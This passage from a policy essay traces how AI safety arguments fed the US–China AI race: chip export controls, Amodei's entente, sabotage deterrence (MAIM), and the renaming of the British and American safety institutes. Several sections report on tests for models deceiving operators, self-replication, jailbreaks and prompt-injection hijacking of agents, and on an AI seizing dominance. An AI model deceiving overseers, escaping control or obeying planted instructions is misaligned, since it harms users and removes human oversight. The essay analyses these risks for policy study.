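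Neither explanation accounts for the change in policy on chips and safety rules in 2025, when the committees, the laws and the rival had stayed the same. The people in charge had changed, and several came from firms with money in AI. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Jacob Helberg, who as a commissioner had told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, became an under secretary of state and is an adviser to the head of Palantir. Commercial interest fits the turn against regulation well, which most large developers and their investors wanted. It fits chip policy less well, because Anthropic and Nvidia wanted opposite policies and both cited the need to beat China.

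Some politicians do not fit this pattern neatly. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, is among the strongest opponents of China in Congress. In September 2023 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework for AI law that called for an independent body to license developers of the most advanced models and for export controls to keep advanced models and chips from China. In January 2025 Hawley proposed cutting American AI research off from China altogether, and that September he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to put the most advanced systems through federal evaluation. He sees both companies that build dangerous AI and a Chinese government that would like to steal it as threats to Americans. Rivalry with China therefore leads to deregulation only for people who also believe that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead, a claim that Abiri disputes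 and that companies have spent heavily to promote.

The administration's response to a safety concern in June 2026 shows how much the available legal tools matter. Anthropic had just released a model called Claude Fable 5, and officials apparently became worried that users could get around its safeguards. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter under export control law, restricting access from abroad and by foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic took the model offline within days of its launch. The administration had dismissed safety regulation, and when it needed to regulate quickly, it used a law that treats foreigners as the danger, even though a method of defeating a model's safeguards works just as well for an American.

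## How were safety advocates' arguments absorbed into the case for competition?

Several of the ideas behind the race to AGI reached Washington through people who were afraid of AGI. They had spent years working out how it might develop, so when ChatGPT made the subject urgent, officials drew on much of their analysis. Advocates of an American lead kept most of that analysis but came to the opposite conclusion.

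### Four claims with two uses

The beliefs that AGI was near and would give its first owner lasting dominance spread in Washington after ChatGPT. Transformer adds a third belief, that AGI would arrive suddenly. A fourth idea, that governments could act through the supply of chips, turned these beliefs into policy. Safety advocates had used all four ideas to argue for caution.

| Claim | Used for caution | Used for competition |
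|---|---|---|
| AGI may come soon | Researchers and lawmakers have little time to prepare, so they should start now or slow development down | The United States has little time to secure a lead, so it should build faster |
| Progress may be sudden | Methods of control could fail before anyone has replaced them, with no small accidents to learn from first | A lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it |
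| The first builder may gain lasting dominance | One project, or the AI itself, could end up ruling everyone | The first builder must be American |
| Chips are the point of leverage | Few companies can make the chips that large projects need, so governments could count them, license the largest projects and check each other's compliance | The United States can keep those chips from China |

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He worried that people might gain such an advantage, and also that an AI system might gain one for itself.

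The four claims leave open whether the builder could control the system. People who argued for racing could therefore accept nearly everything the safety movement said about how near and powerful AGI was, and either deny that alignment was very hard or not mention it.

In practice, using chip controls to compete with China partly conflicts with using them to support an agreement to limit AI development. Such an agreement would require each government to know roughly where the other's advanced chips are. Export controls give Chinese buyers a reason to hide their chips, and Chinese manufacturers a reason to make chips that outsiders cannot count. But enforcing the controls also teaches officials how to trace chips, a skill treaty inspectors would need.

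### Funders, staff and an alliance over chips

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) helped fund CSET, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks while Biden was president. Jason Matheny, whose earlier work helped lead to the chip controls, became president of RAND in 2022. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI a $30 million grant, and Transformer reports that the foundation's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

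These links show that people with safety concerns had access to policymakers, but not that funders dictated anyone's conclusions. RAND's work on AGI received gifts from Open Philanthropy and from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded AI safety research. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania, supports this claim because its contributors disagree about racing itself. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when states can only guess at each other's progress, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks competition is already making companies cut corners. But the editors had asked all the contributors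 about the dynamics of a race to AGI, so the collection took rivalry as its starting point.

Export controls brought safety advocates and China hawks together because each group could support them for its own reasons. Someone who wanted fewer projects near the frontier, or more time for safety research, could support the controls without caring who governed China, and a hawk could support them without believing in AGI. The public justification was Chinese weapons research, a concern already familiar to hawks. The alliance was still visible in January 2025, when Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued for stricter controls in a newspaper article.

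### Amodei's entente

Amodei held both views at once. He and other researchers had left OpenAI to found Anthropic because the pace of progress alarmed them, and in 2023 he signed the extinction statement. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay mostly about the good that AI could do. It included an "entente strategy", which he credited to a RAND draft.

Under this plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply chain, scale up its AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. The carrot was a share in the benefits of powerful AI for countries that supported the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined,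 the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off accepting the offer than fighting a stronger opponent. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union dissolved. The plan closely resembles Aschenbrenner's, except that Amodei relied on a coalition instead of a single national project.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose research group has worked on AI safety since 2017, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He called the entente a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he thought both sides would lose if either built AGI, because engineers were closer to building it than to controlling it. He pointed out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that smarter-than-human AI could take over, but predict that they will keep control of it. He challenged companies to publish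 a plan for controlling AGI, and said that any company claiming to have a secret one was lying, since it would want its competitors to have the plan in case one of them won the race. That is a good reason to publish a plan, but a company might still keep a real one secret, for example because it feared that publishing would show competitors how its systems work.

Tegmark also argued that the entente was against American national security interests, regardless of one's ethics or politics. He and Amodei were trying to persuade much the same audience.

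A commenter on Tegmark's essay thought the dispute came down to which disaster was more likely. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and guessed that he saw a 50 to 75 percent chance of lasting authoritarian rule if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone with those estimates could sincerely fear loss of control and still want to race, by the same kind of comparison as in Katzke and Futerman's example.

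Others made Amodei's plan sound more aggressive. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* describes AI defeating Chinese censorship and helping citizens build a democracy movement, provided that the democracies "secure a monopoly" over the most powerful AI. Amodei had written of a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one". The article also introduces Anthropic as the leading ethical AI company, so the company's reputation for safety helped promote the strategy.

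### The case for chip controls after DeepSeek

When DeepSeek's R1 came close to the best American models in January 2025, apparently at much lower cost, many people concluded that chip controls had failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that the controls had become more important.

He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was already falling about fourfold each year. DeepSeek's earlier model, V3, performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older, so its low cost roughly fit that trend. Companies put such savings into training more capable models instead of buying fewer chips, because the better models are worth so much. AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would therefore still need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

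Amodei was sure that several American companies would have that many chips, so the question was whether China would. If it did, both countries would have such systems, and China might take a commanding lead by directing more talent and money to military uses. If it did not, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a time, and they might be able to make their lead last because AI can help build smarter AI. All four of the safety movement's claims appear in this argument as reasons to compete, but the essay never mentions alignment or loss of control.

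Amodei's strongest point is about smuggling. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth roughly $1 billion, and some had probably arrived illegally. Amodei replies that the controls were never meant to stop shipments of that size, and that hiding $10 billion or $100 billion of trade would be much harder. His argument is weaker on what happens after the United States gets ahead. He calls a durable advantage only a possibility, and he doesn't explain what would make the leader safe from its own systems. He says in a footnote that he wants to prevent Chinese military dominance, but that China should still share in the medical and scientific benefits of AI. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one were not the only choices. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and would gain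 if DeepSeek had fewer chips.

Amodei had been willing to act on a forecast when it came to chips, but in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he applied a different standard to domestic rules. He called for limited rules for now, and said that much stronger action would depend on better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" and on knowing enough about the danger to write rules that could work. He could fairly answer that officials already knew how to restrict chip exports, while nobody yet knew what an effective rule against loss of control would look like. Even so, acting first where the tools exist favours the measures against China.

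### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, their alternative to a Manhattan Project for AGI. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety had organized the extinction statement, while Schmidt (2021) had urged democracies to unite because China was using AI to create "a new form of authoritarianism". Wang had bought a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* in January telling President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

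Their argument begins with a state that is about to build AI far more capable than anyone else's. If it loses control of the system, it endangers everyone. If it keeps control, it can threaten the survival of its rivals. The rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project, whichever outcome is more likely. They also have the means, because damaging an AI project is easier than completing one. Hackers could quietly spoil the long computation that trains a model, and at the extreme a government could bomb a data centre. A state that expects this response should decide not to try for dominance.

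Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which a nuclear attack would have destroyed the attacker too. They think something like it is already emerging. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate and to build data centres away from cities.

Besides deterrence, the strategy calls for nonproliferation and competition. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, for instance by tracking advanced chips and guarding model weights. Competition includes making more AI chips in the United States so that the country depends less on Taiwan. The strategy therefore calls for tracking chips for the sort of reason safety advocates had given, and for making more of them to strengthen one country against another.

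The threat of sabotage also has a precedent within the safety movement. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI. He said its members should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky wanted that threat to enforce a ban that would also bind the countries making it. Under MAIM, the threat stops a rival from dominating, and the powers keep competing short of that point.

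The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy organization linked to the Center for AI Safety, called the paper the "most implementable approach yet to national security in the age of AI". Less than two years after the extinction statement, it urged policymakers to adopt the strategy to "ensure U.S. leadership" and "a beneficial global future".

#### Would it work?

Deterrence of this kind requires governments to see what their rivals are doing. During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile silos. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns against assuming that great powers will have a similarly clear view of each other's progress in AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the same objection to MAIM directly. MIRI adds that there must be a level of progress that a rival can both detect and interrupt before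 it leads to smarter-than-human AI. A rival might miss that point if the decisive advance were a better algorithm, which researchers could test on modest hardware.

Sabotage must also stay possible without being too destructive. Developers who expect attacks will protect their projects. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller lists hardening and hiding facilities as standard ways to discourage an attack. Both would weaken MAIM, which relies on rivals being able to find and damage each other's projects. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects became very resistant to hacking and other quiet interference, only the threat of a missile strike would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. In the paper's view, deterrence is still one of the better alternatives to racing because it slows both sides at once, although it would probably delay progress rather than stop it permanently.

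*The Jackpot Jinx*, a forum essay, attacks the comparison with nuclear weapons. Mutual assured destruction was stable because neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The essay claims that MAIM never reaches one, partly because its inventors misjudged what states would expect to gain from superintelligence. A state that expects a large enough gain may try to build it despite the risk of sabotage.

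James Fearon, also in the RAND collection, doubts that AGI would let any country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or deliver them by other means, and the attacker could never test the plan. If he is right, an American superintelligence would not cancel China's nuclear deterrent, and Beijing would have much less reason to bomb a data centre. Mueller answers this kind of reassurance by arguing that governments act on what they believe, so one that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail might still attack. If so, people who argue publicly that superintelligence will overturn the nuclear balance may be making sabotage more likely, even when they want deterrence to prevent a war.

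AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by arguing that superintelligence would give states reasons to fight whether or not anyone adopted the strategy. This is a good answer to people who blame MAIM for the danger, but it does not show that threatening sabotage would reduce the danger. That depends mostly on whether governments can observe each other's projects.

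### The dispute among safety advocates

When the US–China commission called for an AGI programme in November 2024, some members of the safety movement blamed themselves. In an online discussion among effective altruists, whose donors and members built much of the AI safety field, one participant said they had cried all day over the news. This person wrote that the movement had been careless and self-important, and that its contribution had begun before Aschenbrenner became involved. Another thought Aschenbrenner owed a fair amount of his influence and ideas to the community that had mentored him. Others rejected the blame, pointing out that nobody in the movement had made him write his chapter on China and that most of its members opposed starting a conflict between great powers.

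A harsher critic thought it was predictable that, after advocates had spent years telling people AGI was near and immensely powerful, some listeners would ignore the warning and decide to build it first. One reply was that the claims seemed true, and that people would have realized this anyway as the systems improved. Another was that many advocates had deliberately kept quiet in public about what AI could do.

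These replies defend the warnings, but the criticism of export controls is harder to answer because members of the movement had worked for the controls, and some had celebrated them as a success. Critics in the same discussion saw the controls as a declaration of hostility that would push the two economies apart and make an arms race more likely. The division has lasted, and Tegmark has since written that the AI safety community is splitting into two camps, one of which wants to "Race to superintelligence safely" because it considers superintelligence inevitable.

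Defenders of the security framing credit it with chip controls, government testing institutes and the attention of senior officials, and say that appeals to humanity had achieved little. Their best example is the chip controls, although the Biden administration announced them seven months before the extinction statement, when few people had yet made the humanity-wide case to Congress. Testing institutes are a poor example because Britain and the United States both announced theirs in the week of the 2023 Bletchley summit, when the shared-threat view had more official support than ever before. The security framing may have helped the American institute survive under Trump, whose officials renamed it in 2025 and gave it more work on national security and foreign AI. The commission's AGI proposal showed that officials were listening, but it contained no safety measures.

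### Choice, appropriation or coincidence

Safety advocates did little to cause the rivalry. The early warnings about China and AI did not rely on AGI, and Trump's advisers kept talking about a race even though some doubted that AGI was near. Washington would very probably have raced China on AI even without the safety movement. To that extent, safety advocates and those who warned about China reached compatible conclusions separately.

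Safety advocates gave the race a goal and a reason for urgency, and the evidence suggests they did so mainly by choice. Amodei himself proposed the entente, and Hendrycks co-authored a paper with Wang. They probably acted from conviction as well as tactics, since Werner finds a deep belief that AI is a winner-take-all contest in the early writings of both Amodei and Sam Altman. Framing their concerns around China also let advocates use the export powers that officials already had.

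Appropriation better describes the commission's proposal and the private remarks of Biden's officials that Axios summarized, since both treated AGI as a prize and left out the risk of losing control of it. But Amodei also left out that risk in his essay on DeepSeek, although he believed in it. Outsiders who omitted the warning were sometimes only repeating an insider's argument that had already left it out.

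People could accept the safety movement's premises without supporting a race. Werner also believes AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage, but she still argues for international cooperation because she thinks China might attack Taiwan if it became convinced it was falling permanently behind. By September 2026, Amodei was also asking the industry and governments to coordinate on a slower pace.

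## What happened to the words safety, alignment and control?

By 2026 each of the safety movement's main words had a second meaning in official use. The best evidence is texts that the same office wrote at different dates. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in 2025, so each government had to state its institute's purpose more than once.

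### Safety

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute would "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its staff would test how much a model could help someone build weapons or hack computers, how it might damage society (for instance through bias), how easily users could defeat its safeguards, and whether humans might lose control of it. To assess loss of control, they would check whether the model could deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

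On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Three days earlier Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as risks. It announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It did not mention China or loss of control.

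The renaming changed how ministers presented the institute more than what it could study. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both had a point, since the 2023 paper put security in scope and much of its test programme concerned misuse. But that paper had also promised tests for bias, so the work had changed in that respect. Ten days later, Kyle brought back loss of control in a written statement to Parliament, which said risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). In a letter of the same date to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained the new name by pointing to weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

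The American institute changed more. Under President Biden, its strategy rested on two principles, "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "AI safety depends on science", according to NIST, the federal standards agency that houses it. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" and said they would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never had regulatory power, and its agreements with companies were voluntary before and after the change.

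| | Britain, November 2023 | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the work protects | "The UK and humanity" | British citizens and those of allies | US economic and national security |
| Weapons and hacking | A test area | A priority, with a new team on crime | A test area, under "demonstrable risks" |
| Harm to society, such as bias | A test area | No focus on bias | No mention |
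| Loss of control | A test area | Absent from the press release, present in the statement to Parliament | No mention |
| Foreign models | No separate treatment | The same tests "wherever they come from" | Comparison with American models, plus checks for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Results for the whole world, as a basis for international governance | Research shared with allies | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation, and US dominance of AI standards |

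CAISI's duties include looking for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. Researchers who worry about loss of control look for covert behaviour in every advanced model, because training could produce it in American models as easily as in Chinese ones. An official who wanted to test an American model for deception could still find authority elsewhere in the statement, which covers threats within systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad". The emphasis on demonstrable risks would make such a test harder to justify, since nobody can fully demonstrate a loss of control before it happens.

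Observers disagreed about how much the change to the US AI Safety Institute mattered. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the same core mission under a new name. The official texts support Carvao on the purpose of the work, but MacKenzie is closer on daily practice, because the staff stayed at NIST and still tested models under voluntary agreements.

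### What the renamed institutes test

Some of the things governments now call security threats are dangerous whoever is responsible for them. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in the newsletter *Import AI 465* on the British institute's comparison of closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On 70 tests of narrow hacking skills, GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. It did somewhat worse on a long simulated attack with many linked steps, getting as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5.

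The American institute, CAISI, reached a similar result with its own tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6. The model refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and its users can remove its refusals. The same is true of American open-weight models, so even a government unconcerned about competition with China would want these tests.

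The British institute has also kept studying systems that might not work as their users wish, a different problem from misuse by hackers and bioterrorists. In April 2025, two months after its name changed, it released RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model could copy itself to other computers without human help. It also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition, published in February 2026, treats loss of control as a risk in its own right. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, the institute's mission is now to equip "governments" with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. That is broader than protecting British security but narrower than the original promise to humanity.

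CAISI's 2026 reports on Chinese models contain nothing comparable. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and refusals, and the DeepSeek V4 Pro results cover ability and cost (CAISI, 2026). Neither report tests whether the model deceives its operators or resists correction. The reports are weaker evidence about CAISI's work on American models, since it also works with American developers and may not publish everything it learns. For the GLM-5.2 report it ran American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which would have been difficult without the developers' help. Still, a reader who relied on CAISI's public assessments of Chinese models would conclude that the dangers of AI were misuse, poor security and China catching up.

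### Alignment

The UK government's 2023 *AI Safety Summit introduction* connected alignment directly to loss of control. According to the document, the risks could come from advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". Engineers usually emphasize intentions, because they can check whether a system did what someone meant it to do. The word "values" raises the question of whose values, but the British text did not need to answer it, because "our" referred to people as opposed to machines.

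American officials answered it in 2025. The AI Action Plan had a section on making frontier AI protect "American values", and according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*, it called for tests of Chinese models' alignment with state narratives. CAISI ran such a test on DeepSeek. It compared three of the company's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and published the results on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports the main findings:

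- On hacking and software tasks, the best American model solved over 20 percent more than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model matched the best DeepSeek model's performance at a cost 35 percent lower on average.
- When testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8 percent.
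- Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely, on average, to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives.

Hijacking is the finding closest to alignment in the technical sense, since a hijacked agent stops pursuing its user's aims, but CAISI classed it as a security problem. The test of political narratives doesn't measure alignment in that sense. Chinese rules issued in 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so a model that repeats the party's line is probably doing what its developer intended. An engineer would call that model well aligned on this point, but would object to whose aims it serves.

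The political gap was also smaller than "four times" suggests. iHLS, a trade publication, reports that the test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party claims in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3 percent for American models. The difference is real, especially for readers of Chinese, but the questions were chosen to detect Chinese propaganda and could not show whether American models repeat falsehoods from Washington.

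Lutnick called the study a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI "is dangerous and shortsighted". The only foreign models CAISI had tested were Chinese, so it had no evidence about French or Canadian systems. A reaction quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described Chinese models as both "easier to subvert" and more likely to push the party's narratives. This treated vulnerability to hackers and bias toward Beijing as a single fault, although better engineering would fix only the vulnerability.

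In December 2025 CAISI made the political sense of "alignment" an official measurement. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, included a "CCP alignment score", the average share of party talking points that a model agrees with. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English. On the same questions DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested, scored about as high in Chinese. CAISI had added questions since its September report on DeepSeek, so the scores in the two reports are not directly comparable.

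The score does not appear in CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 or GLM-5.2 in July. Those reports also include results favorable to the Chinese companies. V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. The evaluators evidently did not write their reports to match Lutnick's statements. Alignment gained a political meaning in American official use without losing its original technical one. In July 2025, for example, the British institute launched a fund of about £15 million for research on alignment in the technical sense.

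### Control

The case for a change in meaning is weakest for "control". Officials had spoken of export controls for decades, so the Commerce Department needed no new sense of the word to restrict chips in 2022. The phrase "loss of control" kept its meaning too. Officials in Washington changed which of the two subjects, export controls or loss of control, they wrote about. Neither the word "control" nor the worry about losing it appears in CAISI's list of duties, although Lutnick's statement ends by saying that CAISI will work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls.

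Officials now also judged chip policy by which country would lead. In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce authorized exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. It said the approvals would "promote continued American AI dominance". Biden's officials had pursued the same lead by withholding chips. The department has control in the sense that it can approve or refuse a shipment, but its decision does not affect whether anyone can control the systems that the buyers train.

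The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter about Claude Fable 5 connected export law with control of an AI system, but the rules limited who could use the model and did not regulate its behaviour.

### Superintelligence

After Bostrom's 2014 book, writers generally used "superintelligence" to discuss a danger or a prize. In September 2026 the US government began using it for AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed at their Washington summit to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

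Trump had disliked the old name for more than a year. At an event for the AI Action Plan in July 2025, he said he couldn't stand the word "artificial", asked for a different name and called the technology "genius". If that was still his reason, he chose the new name because it sounded better, and the choice is not evidence that he believed machines had surpassed people or might escape their control.

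Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence", according to a Reuters report that month, but it did not adopt the term. In a statement of 26 September, which The Express Tribune covered in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, China called the planned talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American account describes an agreement on vocabulary, but the Chinese statement is better evidence of what Beijing had accepted.

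The new usage makes official language harder to interpret. An American promise to manage the risks of "super intelligence" could now refer to a customer-service chatbot. A treaty limiting superintelligence would cover no existing system under the old definition and nearly all AI under the new one, so negotiators would have to define the word first. Researchers who count mentions of the term will also find more after September 2026, many of them unrelated to fear of AGI.

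### Was safety co-opted before 2025?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations caused "safety" to lose its proper meaning before either government dropped the word. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies. They judge uses of the word by the standards of safety engineering, the discipline applied to nuclear plants and aircraft.

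Safety engineers begin with a threshold, the level of risk above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on nuclear power, proposed an upper limit for nuclear plants of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. He thought technologists should calculate risks and a democratic society should decide which ones to accept. Engineers then show that a particular system, in a particular setting, meets the threshold. One common scale grades protective systems by how often they fail when needed, from up to one failure in ten for the loosest grade to no more than one in 10,000 for the strictest.

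Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI laboratories kept this vocabulary without the thresholds. A "safety case" is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead used safety cases to help set targets, although engineers would expect to have targets before they started. Other frameworks included claims that a model would not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but did not define catastrophe or set a limit on its probability. "Red-teaming", which in cybersecurity means staging a realistic attack to see how an organization responds, came to mean prompting a model until it produced something harmful.

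Khlaaf and Myers West blame both the supposed race with China and "speculative" existential risks for this. They think the two fears reinforce each other because both draw attention to how powerful AI might become and away from whether existing systems work reliably enough to use. This differs from the claim that rivalry displaced the shared-threat view. If they are right, the engineer's idea of safety was displaced earlier, partly by people who warned about extinction.

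Their evidence about vocabulary is strong, since anyone can compare the laboratories' definitions with the older ones. The British institute also fits their description, even in its original form. According to its 2023 founding paper, it would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions, so it never had a safety threshold that could be dropped.

That fact also complicates their claim that thresholds were weakened. They show that general-purpose models had no agreed threshold, not that anyone lowered one. Their nearest example is a Pentagon task force on generative AI, which led to a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", but they concede that there are few details about its testing. They also describe Israeli forces in Gaza using mobile phone signals to estimate how many civilians were in an area, which would miss children without phones and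 anyone whose battery had died. This is a serious example of careless military use, but they do not trace it to any laboratory's definition of safety.

They also treat "AI safety" proponents too much as a single group. They cite the newspaper article by Amodei and Pottinger and a *TIME* article by Hendrycks and Schmidt, among other sources, for the arms-race argument. Amodei did argue for an American lead, but Hendrycks and Schmidt wanted the threat of sabotage to restrain a race for dominance, and Tegmark wanted neither country to build AGI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) is similarly quick to interpret the renamed British body's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory as a turn towards military use of AI, although the government's press release describes a partnership for assessing risks.

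Khlaaf and Myers West are more persuasive about how vagueness hurt the safety movement. After his remark about hand-wringing, Vance said that the future would be won by building things such as "reliable power plants", which are reliable largely because of safety engineering. If "safety" had still meant safety engineering, he could not easily have set it against reliability. Khlaaf and Myers West also appeal to American interests, warning that untested AI would leave American forces exposed to China. Abiri likewise appeals to American interests in his argument against deregulation.

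Their hardest problem is loss of control, because nobody can calculate a reliable failure rate for an event that has not happened on a large scale. They treat this as a reason to set speculation about it aside. A strict safety engineer might instead conclude that developers should not deploy a system unless they can show that its risk is below an accepted threshold. That rule would stop both American and Chinese AGI developers, much as Tegmark and other opponents of the race had asked.

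## Is China in fact racing to AGI?

The rivalry framing depends on a claim of fact, that a rival is trying to get AGI first. The US–China commission published almost no evidence for it in 2024, but researchers have since collected a good deal that bears on it. American speeches tend to run three different claims together:

- The Chinese state is racing to AGI. Its leaders think AGI is close, and they are directing money, chips and people towards building it before the United States does.
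- Chinese companies are racing to AGI, with or without the state.
- China competes with the United States in AI generally, for customers, industrial uses and military power.

Hardly anyone disputes that China competes in AI. But the argument for an American crash programme also depends on China trying to build a machine that matches people at everything, and a country can want the best factory robots and drones without trying to do that.

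### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies extreme risks from AI, rejects the claim that the Chinese state is racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* similarly argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

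Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, report in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a large investment in anything like a Manhattan Project.

The fact that Americans do most of the talking about a race is, by itself, weak evidence that China isn't racing, since a government trying to win quietly would not talk about it. Ó hÉigeartaigh also wants Washington to cooperate with Beijing on AI risks, which is easier to argue for if Beijing isn't racing. He co-wrote the working paper behind Transformer's article on the race narrative, so his paper, his essay with Loke and that article are nearly a single source. The Chinese plans and spending figures are easier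 to check.

### What the national plans contain

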